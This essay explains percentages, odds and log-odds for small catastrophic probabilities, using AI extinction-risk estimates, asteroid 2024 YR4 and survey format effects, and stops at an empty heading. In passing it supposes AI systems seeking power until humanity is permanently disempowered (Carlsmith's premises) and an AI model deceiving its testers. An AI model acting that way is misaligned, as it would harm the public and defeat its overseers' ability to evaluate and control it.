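# Percentages, odds and log-odds in reasoning about small catastrophic probabilities

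## Ways of writing a small probability

People write probabilities as percentages, as "1 in X", as odds and, mostly in statistics and forecasting, as log-odds. Each format can be converted into the others without losing information, but small probabilities look very different in each. The format affects what number people give, how worried readers become and how far apart two experts seem to be. Doctors, insurers and safety regulators all have to choose a format for rare disasters. The same choice now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the people who build advanced AI think it could wipe out humanity, and they often estimate the probability.

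One such number comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that adapted the question for a Harvard audience, gives the median of the researchers' 1,321 answers as 5%. Here is that median in each format:

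- Percentage: 5%
- 1-in-X format: 1 in 20
- Odds: 1 to 19
- Log-odds: −4.25 bits

Suppose a researcher who gave this answer reads a persuasive paper and lowers the estimate to 2.5%. This change can be described in several ways. The estimate has fallen by two and a half percentage points, which sounds like very little, but it has also halved. It has gone from "1 in 20" to "1 in 40", where the larger second number means a smaller risk. The log-odds have dropped by slightly more than one bit.

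### Definitions and conversions

Turing (2015) defined the probability of an event, given certain evidence, as the proportion of cases in which one may expect it to happen. The definition is in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper from the Second World War that was not typeset until 2015. Turing wrote that if 20% of men live to 70, someone who knows only that Hitler is a man should give him a probability of 0.2 of reaching that age, while someone who also knows that he is already 52 should say about 0.5. There are no past cases of AI catastrophe from which to take a proportion, so its probability expresses how strongly a person believes it will happen, but the arithmetic is the same.

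Write $p$ for the probability, as a number between 0 and 1. Then:

- The percentage is $100p$.
- In the 1-in-X format, $X = 1/p$, and going back, $p = 1/X$.
- The odds are $o = p/(1-p)$, and going back, $p = o/(1+o)$.
- The log-odds in bits are $L = \log_2(p/(1-p))$, and going back, $p = 2^L/(1+2^L)$.

For a probability of 5%, the odds are 0.05/0.95, which is 1/19 or about 0.053, and the base-2 logarithm of the odds is −4.25 bits. Adding one bit doubles the odds, and subtracting one halves them. A tenfold change in the odds (an order of magnitude) is 3.32 bits. Statisticians usually take natural logarithms instead, which multiplies every log-odds figure by 0.693.

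People can easily confuse "1 in 20" with "odds of 1 to 20". The first is 5%. The second means one chance for and twenty against, which is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. That difference is small, but the same mistake matters more at higher probabilities, since 1 in 2 is 50% and odds of 1 to 2 are about 33%.

| Percentage | 1-in-X format | Odds | Log-odds (bits) | Base-2 log of the probability itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
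| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | −19.93 | −19.93 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −9.96 | −9.97 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | −6.63 | −6.64 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | −4.25 | −4.32 |
| 20% | 1 in 5 | 1 to 4 | −2.00 | −2.32 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 99% | 1 in 1.01 | 99 to 1 | +6.63 | −0.01 |

### Where odds and probabilities part company

The last two columns of the table are nearly the same at the top and very different at the bottom, because the odds are larger than the probability by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. That factor is 1.001 at 0.1%, about 1.01 at 1% and 1.11 at 10%. Below about 10%, then, odds and probability are roughly equal, and log-odds are orders of magnitude in a different unit. Going from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 adds 3.3 bits, and so does going from there to 1 in 10,000.

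A tenfold rise in probability adds a nearly constant amount to the log-odds only when both probabilities are small. A rise from 5% to 50% adds 4.25 bits, and one from 9.9% to 99% adds 9.8 bits. Probability cannot exceed 100%, while odds grow without limit, so 99% is 99 to 1 and 99.9% is 999 to 1. Log-odds are symmetric around 50%. If an event has log-odds of −6.63 bits, the log-odds that it doesn't happen are +6.63 bits.

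For AI risk, both ends of the probability scale matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by named people, from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%. The higher figure cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, although the difference of 0.09 of a percentage point looks like rounding. In log-odds, that is a change of 3.3 bits, the same size as a move from 1% to about 9%. LeCun's figure has no lower bound, so it could mean 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a million, which are 5.6 bits apart.

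A logarithmic scale for the probability itself, common in charts, helps only at the low end. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) has such a chart. In the study, 241 language models answered the researchers' survey question, with a median of 10.0% and the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The choice of scale hardly matters for that range, which spans 2.2 doublings of the probability and 2.4 bits of log-odds. It would matter for a researcher who answered 99%, because a logarithmic probability scale puts 50% and 99% about as far apart as 1% and 2%.

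### Three ways of comparing two probabilities

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI worked together on forecasts. The "concerned" participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a strong record in past tournaments), put it at 0.12%.

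- By subtraction, 19.88 percentage points.
- By division, a factor of about 167.
- In log-odds, 7.7 bits, which means that their odds differ by a factor of about 208.

If the question is instead the chance that no such catastrophe happens, the answers become 80% and 99.88%. They are still 19.88 percentage points apart, and 7.7 bits apart in log-odds, but the ratio between them falls from 167 to 1.25. Anyone who compares probabilities by dividing them therefore has to say which outcome the probabilities are for and use the same outcome throughout.

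That reversal doesn't affect the size of a change measured in percentage points or in log-odds, but a change that is small on one scale can be large on the other. Each row below shows a rise of exactly one percentage point.

| Change | Points | Ratio | Log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1.1% | 1 | 11 | 3.47 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 2 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

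I would be a mistake to ask which column is correct.

Multiplying the difference between two probabilities, in percentage points, by the size of the loss gives the change in expected loss. The difference between their log-odds, in bits, is the amount of evidence needed to move someone from one probability to the other.

News reports often fail to distinguish absolute from relative change. A rise from 2% to 3% is an absolute change of one percentage point and a relative change of 50%. A report can correctly say that the risk went up by 50%, but a reader who doesn't know the starting figure may well take this to mean a rise of 50 percentage points.

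### Where log-odds came from

Measuring belief in logarithms of odds owes a good deal to wartime code-breaking. At Bletchley Park, Turing worked on the German navy's Enigma machine, which used three wheels out of a set of eight. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, explains that this allowed 336 wheel orders, too many for the code-breaking machines of the time to search. Turing devised Banburismus, a statistical method for identifying the right-most wheel. Under the odds form of Bayes' rule, each clue multiplied the odds on a theory by some factor, and a calculation could involve thousands of factors. Turing used logarithms so that clerks could add instead of multiplying.

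The unit was the ban, a factor of ten in the odds. Daily work used the deciban, which is a tenth of a ban, or about a third of a bit. The name came from Banbury, the town where the sheets were printed. Turing used the unit for beliefs as well as for evidence. One worked example ends with a theory "12.1 deciban up on evens", or about 16 to 1 in favour.

I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, spent much of his career promoting the idea under the name "weight of evidence". Turing did not know that the philosopher Charles Peirce had used that name for the same quantity in 1878. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979), Good thought that a deciban or half-deciban was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition could perceive. One deciban takes 50% to 55.7%, and it takes 1% to 1.26%. If Good was right, people can feel a shift of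 a quarter of a percentage point near 1% but need a shift of several points near 50%. Good offered this threshold as an impression and cited no experiment.

The word "logit", another name for log-odds, has a separate origin in laboratory biology. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, was studying how the share of organisms that die depends on the dose they receive, which calls for a curve that stays between 0 and 1 however large the dose. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, recounts that in 1944 Berkson proposed the logistic curve, for which the natural log-odds rise in a straight line, and coined "logit" by analogy with "probit", an existing method. Colleagues derided the word at first, but others were beginning to favour log-odds as a quantity. Barnard (2001), in *"Logit", "Lod" and Log-Odds*, reprints a 1949 remark by the statistician George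 Barnard that odds have great advantages over probabilities, with "greater advantages still in working in terms of logarithms of odds".

### What "p(doom)" means

In conversation, most numbers for AI risk are called "p(doom)". The term started as shorthand on internet forums and became widely known in 2023. Scribner says insiders use it for how likely they think AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, and adds that some speakers mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people can compare their figures only if they agree on the event, the deadline and the conditions.

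Two probabilities can differ because they describe different events. The survey in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Human extinction would count as one, so nobody can consistently give extinction the higher probability, but someone can consistently give 8% for such a catastrophe and 1% for extinction. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* uses the word "could". Read literally, it gives the chance that AI will become able to kill everyone, which is much less alarming than the same chance that it will do so.

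When a probability is repeated, its deadline gets lost even faster. The researcher in that headline was Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the sentence and a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. Hubinger's decade ends in 2036. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% over four years.

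Conditions are harder to spot, because speakers often leave them out. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets Hubinger's estimate beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams sounds the most pessimistic but may not be. Suppose, for illustration, that he thought regulation or a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would reduce the risk to 10%. His overall figure would be half of 70% plus half of 10%, or 40%.

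The Harvard study had the same difficulty. Before the event, its audience gave a median of about 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%, but its version of the question added a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists that change among the likely reasons for the gap, along with a self-selected audience, multiple-choice answers and the two years or more between the surveys.

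Even with all of this settled, the estimates are rough. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner notes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who puts it above 95%, has called such numbers "pretty rough log-odds" and complained that forcing one's intuitions into those terms may do violence to the mind. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Defenders of p(doom) reply that even a crude number distinguishes someone who puts the risk at 0.1% from someone who puts it at 50%, when both might say they take it seriously.

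Yudkowsky's phrase also points to how percentages can make an uncertain estimate look precise when it is near 0% or 100%. Suppose a person's log-odds are uncertain by two bits in either direction. Around 50%, that means a range of 20% to 80%, which is plainly imprecise. The same uncertainty gives a range of 83% to 98.7% around 95%, and 1.3% to 17% around 5%.

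## How new evidence moves a small probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, takes its simplest form in odds. Let $H$ be a claim, such as "this AI system is dangerous", and let $E$ be a piece of evidence. Once someone has seen the evidence, the probabilities that the claim is true and that it is false become

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)} \qquad P(\text{not } H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}{P(E)}$$

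Here $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. Both equations contain $P(E)$, the overall probability of the evidence, so dividing one by the other removes it:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. In log-odds the multiplication becomes addition, as it did for Turing's clerks:

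$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} + \log_2(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

Each independent piece of evidence therefore adds or subtracts a fixed number of bits, whatever the starting probability. Two pieces are independent in this sense if seeing one would not change the probability of the other, both when the claim is true and when it is false.

Suppose a safety test gives a worrying result that is ten times as probable if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. Four people see the result, and their priors (the probabilities they gave to danger beforehand) were 0.01%, 1%, 20% and 90%. For the person at 1%, odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, which is 10 chances in 109, or about 9.2%.

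| Before | After | Change in points | Ratio | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0999% | 0.09 | 9.99 | 3.32 |
| 1% | 9.17% | 8.17 | 9.17 | 3.32 |
| 20% | 71.4% | 51.4 | 3.57 | 3.32 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 8.90 | 1.10 | 3.32 |

All four have responded correctly to the same evidence. Someone who heard only the changes in percentage points might think the person at 20% had overreacted and the person at 0.01% had ignored the test. The change in points is largest for someone who starts at about 24% and would move to 76%. For probabilities that stay below a few percent, multiplying the probability by the likelihood ratio gives nearly the right answer.

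Evidence can also be very weak, especially when it consists of nothing happening. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* has an example about sending weapons to Ukraine. On one theory, each new weapon carries a 2% chance that Putin launches a tactical nuclear weapon, and on the other the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three new weapons arrive without a launch should lower their probability for the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. Each delivery without a launch has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, or about −0.03 bits, so it takes about 34 of them to halve the odds. The same arithmetic would apply to a theory that each new generation of AI models carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, so a handful of safe releases would be only weak evidence against it.

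### Christiano's two forecasters

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, known as "Death with Dignity", proposed valuing actions by how much they improve humanity's log-odds of survival. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that he disagreed with most of its empirical claims but liked its use of log-odds.

Christiano imagined a research success that both he and Yudkowsky would consider incredibly important, such as a practical way to understand what an AI model knows about the world. It might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%.

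| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of doom | 20% to 10% | 99% to 98% |
| Fall in points | 10 | 1 |
| Fall relative to the starting risk | 50% | 1% |
| Chance of survival multiplied by | 1.125 | 2 |
| Fall in bits | 1.17 | 1.01 |

Christiano's update is ten times as large as Yudkowsky's in percentage points, but nearly the same size in bits. Christiano thought that people were mixing up how much a piece of work helps with how doomed humanity is anyway. Bits mostly measure how much the work helps, and he didn't think that was the real disagreement. He expected people with very different views to find it much easier to agree that something reduces doom by one bit than that it cuts doom in half. He made up the numbers to illustrate this, so they can't show that he and Yudkowsky would agree about a real result.

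Another reader wasn't sure what log-odds added to other ways of stating a probability, and had seen no argument about the chance of success rigorous enough to make the mathematics useful. Someone replied that the problem is like opening a combination lock in the dark. Learning that the first digit is 3 is worth 3.32 bits, and two people can agree on that even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten. Another reply gave an example without logarithms, in which the survivors of a plane crash are swimming west towards land. They can agree on how far they have swum even if one thinks the shore is just over the horizon and another thinks it is a thousand miles away.

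Both analogies assume that everyone measures progress in the same units. A further comment gave a condition for this to hold. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research passes some threshold $T$, and that quality follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with average $m$ and spread $s$. The natural log-odds of success are then $(m-T)/s$. Raising $m$ by a given amount adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, wherever they think the threshold is, provided that they agree on $s$.

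With a normal distribution, the more familiar bell curve, the number of bits added by the same shift depends on the starting probability. Raising the average by half a standard deviation adds 1.16 bits for someone who gave success a 50% chance, but 1.80 bits for someone who gave it 1%. Two people who agree exactly on what a piece of research achieved can therefore still disagree about how many bits it added.

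Christiano's preference has some experimental support. Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021) distinguish the probability of a hypothesis from the impact of evidence on it, using a set of 12 white circles, 12 black circles, 20 white triangles and 4 black triangles. Someone draws a figure at random and reveals that it is a circle. This lowers the probability that the figure is white from about 67% (32 of 48) to 50%. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so the shape provides one bit of evidence against white.

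In *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016) compared people's judgments of a hypothesis's probability with their judgments of the impact of evidence, using the same materials. The judgments of impact were more accurate and more consistent over time. That is encouraging, although accuracy is different from agreement between people who start from 20% and 99%.

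### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, the public could watch astronomers revise the probability that an asteroid would hit Earth. A telescope in Chile had found the asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to severely damage a local region, and some of its possible orbits led to an impact on 22 December 2032.

On 29 January 2025, the European Space Agency (ESA) put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at 1.2%, consistent with NASA's independent estimate. By 6 February the estimate had risen to 1.8%, and ESA expected it to rise further and then fall if the asteroid followed the usual pattern. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or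 larger. Six days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) gave 0.004%.

| Change in the estimate | Points | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% to 3.1% (29 January to 18 February) | +1.90 | +1.40 |
| 3.1% to 1.5% (19 February) | −1.60 | −1.07 |
| 1.5% to 0.28% (20 February) | −1.22 | −2.44 |
| 0.28% to 0.004% (24 February) | −0.28 | −6.13 |
| Whole fall, 3.1% to 0.004% | −3.10 | −9.64 |

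The fall was about 1.6 times as large as the rise when measured in percentage points, but almost seven times as large in bits. More than half of the fall in points came on the first day, while most of the fall in bits came at the end, when the probability was already too close to zero to drop by many more points.

The two space agencies' estimates also seemed to converge or diverge depending on the scale. At the peak, NASA's figure was 3.1% and ESA's was 2.8%, a difference of 0.3 percentage points, or 0.15 bits of log-odds. A week later, ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gave 0.001% against NASA's 0.004%, a difference of only 0.003 percentage points but two bits.

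The estimate rose before it collapsed because, as ESA explained, Earth filled a larger fraction of the region of possible asteroid positions as astronomers narrowed it down. For example, the possible positions might form a long strip, all equally likely, with Earth covering 1.8% of it. New observations then rule out a tenth of the strip. There is a 90% chance that Earth is in the part that remains, in which case it covers 2% of the shorter strip. There is a 10% chance that Earth was in the discarded part, in which case the impact probability drops to zero. The average, weighted by these chances, is 1.8%, the same as before.

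So most nights of observation raise the probability slightly, until one lowers it sharply. NASA's estimate of a lunar impact followed the same pattern, rising from 0.8% to 1.7% during February 2025 and later to 4.3%, before observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out an impact. NASA (2026) noted that astronomers had learned more about the asteroid's position and that its path had not shifted. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the same observations exclude any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

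### Which updates a person should expect

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that the direction of an update can be predictable, as long as the average update is zero. ESA's warning that the figure would probably rise was therefore not a reason to raise it at once.

Carlsmith gives an example about GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Suppose there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and that doom is 50% likely if it is and 10% likely if it isn't. The overall probability of doom is then 42%. When we learn whether GPT-6 is scary smart, there is an 80% chance that this probability will rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points, so the average change is zero.

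This balance holds for probabilities but not for log-odds. In the same example, the possible changes are +0.47 bits and −2.70 bits, and their probability-weighted average is −0.17 bits. Checking whether expected updates cancel out therefore requires averaging the percentages, even for someone who tracks the evidence in bits.

The same reasoning limits how often a small probability can rise by a large factor. If a person's probability is now $p$, the chance that it will ever reach $x$ times $p$ is at most $1/x$, because otherwise the average of their future estimates would be higher than $p$. Doubling should have at most a 50% chance, and a tenfold rise at most a 10% chance. Carlsmith points out that a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is only 0.09 percentage points, but the person should have been at least 90% sure that it would never happen.

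The chance that 2024 YR4's estimated impact probability would rise from 1.2% to 3.1% could have been as high as 39%, so the rise was not very surprising. The collapse that followed was even more likely, since the asteroid had a 96.9% chance of missing even at the peak. Everyone should have expected the log-odds of impact to fall by many bits.

The limit is severe for people who give very low probabilities. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk from AI at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. (Percentages this small are easy to misread. Carlsmith first converted the figure to 1 in 500,000, and a reader corrected this to 1 in 50 million, but both were wrong.) The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should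 think there is less than a 1% chance that their estimate will ever drop to 99%.

A person who thinks doom is unlikely may still reasonably expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If no sign appears saying the river is safe, the risk rises to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive and likely to be safe will get a little more worried as it approaches, but a jump to 50% would need some other explanation.

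Carlsmith had his own jump to explain. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity. It multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each of them conditional on the ones before:

- 65% that it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works
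- 80% that there are strong incentives to build them
- 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy
- 65% that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing perhaps a trillion dollars of damage
- 40% that this grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good
- 95% that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%.

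Moving from 5% to 10% is a change of five percentage points, or 1.08 bits of log-odds, and corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.1. Modest changes to the premises can produce a shift this large. For example, adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the product from 5.1% to 12.0%.

New evidence may not have been the main reason, though. In the essay, Carlsmith says he realised soon after publication that 5% was too low. He gave such systems a 65% chance of arriving, so his figure implied that if they did arrive, he would be about 92% sure of survival. He expected to be far more frightened than that. He had doubled an estimate that should have had less than a 50% chance of doubling, and he wasn't sure he had seen enough evidence to justify it. He decided it was best "to just say oops" and try to be more accurate. The 1.08 bits measure the change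 in his estimate, which may differ from how much he learned.

Carlsmith writes in the report's footnotes that his central estimate varied from about 1% to 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations came to mind. That range is 3.46 bits wide, more than three times the published revision. By the limit on rises, a person at 1% should give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%, so such swings can't all be responses to evidence.

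A reader of the essay made a similar calculation for someone whose estimate goes back and forth between 20% and 30%. Each rise can have a probability of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so ten full cycles should have a probability below half a percent. Carlsmith passes on Grace's suggestion that people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once, and that their estimates change with the part they are thinking about.

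### How people interpret a revised forecast

People judge a revised forecast partly by the number it replaced. The University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?* describes research by Sam Maglio and Evan Polman in which an event seemed more likely when its probability had risen to 30% than when it had fallen to 30%.

Pacific Standard's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making* adds that the result held for topics as different as climate change, alien life and male birth control pills. Revising a probability also affected decisions. At a farmers' market, slightly raising the estimated probability that an expensive wine was defective led people to choose a much cheaper, lower-quality one.

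Part of the reason may be that people expect a revised estimate to keep moving in the same direction. In one experiment, Norwegian students read about a climate scientist who gave a 70% probability to a certain rise in temperature. Some read that her earlier estimate had been 60%, and on average they predicted that her next one would be 75.4%. Others read that it had been 80%, and on average they predicted 62.2%.

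The students might have reasoned that human experts change their minds too slowly, which would make a further move in the same direction more likely. But most American participants in a follow-up still extrapolated when a computer model had produced the forecasts. Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, call this extrapolation the "trend effect" and found that it persisted when people thought about the forecast more deliberately.

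If a forecaster has already used all the available evidence, their next forecast should, on average, equal their current one. The students should have answered 70% in both cases. The forecast might have been more likely to move one way, as it was for the asteroid, but then a move the other way would have been larger.

These experiments suggest that a 1.5% risk from 2024 YR4 would have sounded worse in early February, when the estimate was rising, than on 19 February, when it was falling. They also suggest that people who read that Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to over 10% will be more worried than if he had given the higher figure all along, and may expect him to reach 20%. Converting the figures to log-odds wouldn't remove this effect, because a rise in probability is also a rise in log-odds.

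### Overlapping evidence and guessed likelihood ratios

Adding up bits is only correct if the pieces of evidence are independent, and evidence about AI risk often overlaps. Suppose someone starts at 1% and hears ten arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the arguments are independent, they add ten bits and raise the probability to 91%. If they are only three independent arguments repeated in different words, they add three bits and raise it to 7.5%.

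The remedy is to ask how much each new piece adds once the earlier ones are known. For a second piece of evidence, the correct likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid H, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H, E_1)}$$

If the second piece of evidence merely repeats the first, its likelihood ratio given the first is 1 and it adds nothing. People find it hard to judge how much the evidence overlaps. Carlsmith warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, a group far more concerned about it than average. Five worried colleagues who have read the same papers and persuaded one another provide much less evidence than five strangers who became worried separately. He saw the same danger in multiplying the probabilities of his six premises. People who don't fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true may treat the premises as less correlated than they are,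 which makes the product too low.

The likelihood ratios are also uncertain. For 2024 YR4, astronomers knew the laws of motion and the accuracy of their telescopes, so they could calculate how well each observation fitted an orbit that hits Earth. Nobody can do this for evidence such as an AI model deceiving its testers, because it would require knowing how often such deception occurs in worlds that end in catastrophe and in worlds that don't. If someone who starts at 1% thinks the likelihood ratio is between 3 and 30, their new probability is between 2.9% and 23%.

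People may disagree about whether the likelihood ratio is above or below 1. An AI accident that does limited damage is evidence that developers can't control their systems, but it could also frighten governments and companies into being more careful. Carlsmith expected quite a few such warnings before any very large failure, which was one of his reasons for thinking the large failure might not happen. After the same accident, one person could reasonably add one bit to the log-odds of catastrophe while another subtracted one.

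## How the answer format changes the estimate people give

People's estimates also change depending on how the question is asked. The largest known case involving extinction comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and spent four months trying to persuade each other. FRI also asked 912 college graduates some of the questions. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with FRI, says the graduates came largely from the UK and the US.

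The graduates first answered in percentages. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. They also resemble the answers of a different American sample of 395 people, whose median estimates *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports as 1%, 5% and 20% for extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. Those three estimates are fairly consistent with each other, since a constant 5% chance per century would mean 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500.

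FRI then asked the graduates again in a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to give the chance of each catastrophe as "1-in-X" by filling in X.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after examples | Smaller by a factor of | Change in bits |
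|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 | −19.6 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | −19.2 |

(Some later accounts give 1 in 30 million as the figure for extinction from any cause, but it was the figure for AI.)

With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a 1 in 30 million chance is an expected loss of about 270. The worrying safety test in the previous section had a likelihood ratio of 10, or 3.32 bits. It would take nearly six independent reassuring results of that strength to bring someone from 2% down to 1 in 30 million, but the examples of lightning and presidents contained no evidence about AI.

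In the podcast transcript *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, discusses the survey and explains why he tried the second version. He suspected that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI causing human extinction. When the journalist asked whether that meant a zero chance, she said, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%," which is slightly less than the chance of rolling a six on a die.

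### Separating the format from the examples

FRI changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the survey which of them lowered the estimates. Repeating the question may also have lowered them. Everyone had already answered in percentages, and people who are asked a question again may suspect that their first answer was wrong.

Readers debated this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One reader thought the survey was very strong evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, and thought percentages themselves anchor people to the range from 1 to 99. Another expected the list of rare events to matter more than the format. The first reader replied that the effect would persist even with minimal examples, because people mostly see "1 in X" used for tiny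 chances, as in lotteries, and percentages used for things like elections.

A commenter who leaned the other way proposed an experiment with two versions. The first gives rare examples in percentages: 50% for the coin, 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the presidency. The second gives common examples as 1 in X, such as 1 in 6 for a particular roll of a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. These are the two combinations missing from FRI's survey:

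| Median for extinction from AI | Percentage | 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| Common examples, or none | 2% | no data |
| Rare examples | no data | 1 in 30 million |

Researchers could separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the format by giving each of the four combinations to a different random group. Suppose, for illustration, that people who saw rare examples and answered in percentages gave a median of 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. Then the examples would account for a factor of 1,000 in the drop, and the format for the remaining factor of 600. Using the group that saw common examples and answered in the form "1 in X" could give a different split, if the format matters more when people have just seen rare events. Separate groups would also avoid the problem of asking the same people twice.

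In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Alexander Persoskie and Julie Downs (2015) ran three experiments in which people estimated the chances of unlikely hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some also saw a risk ladder (a list of hazards in order of probability) or a few comparison risks. The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and this effect was no weaker among people who had seen the ladder or comparison risks.

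The examples also tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while estimates for more common hazards changed less. They did not make people's numbers agree any better with the ratings they gave on other types of scale. Neither of the two scales was a percentage and the hazards were not extinction, so the experiments can't show how much of FRI's factor of 600,000 came from the examples, but they make it unlikely that all of it did.

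FRI's own follow-up suggests that the examples caused much of the difference in people's estimates. Karger says that when the institute surveyed the public again with the rarest examples removed from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. He suggests that they might be badly miscalibrated, or might be choosing the lowest number to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, "1 in 30 million" means something closer to "very unlikely" than to a specific probability, and multiplying it by 8 billion lives makes little sense.

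### Why the formats pull apart

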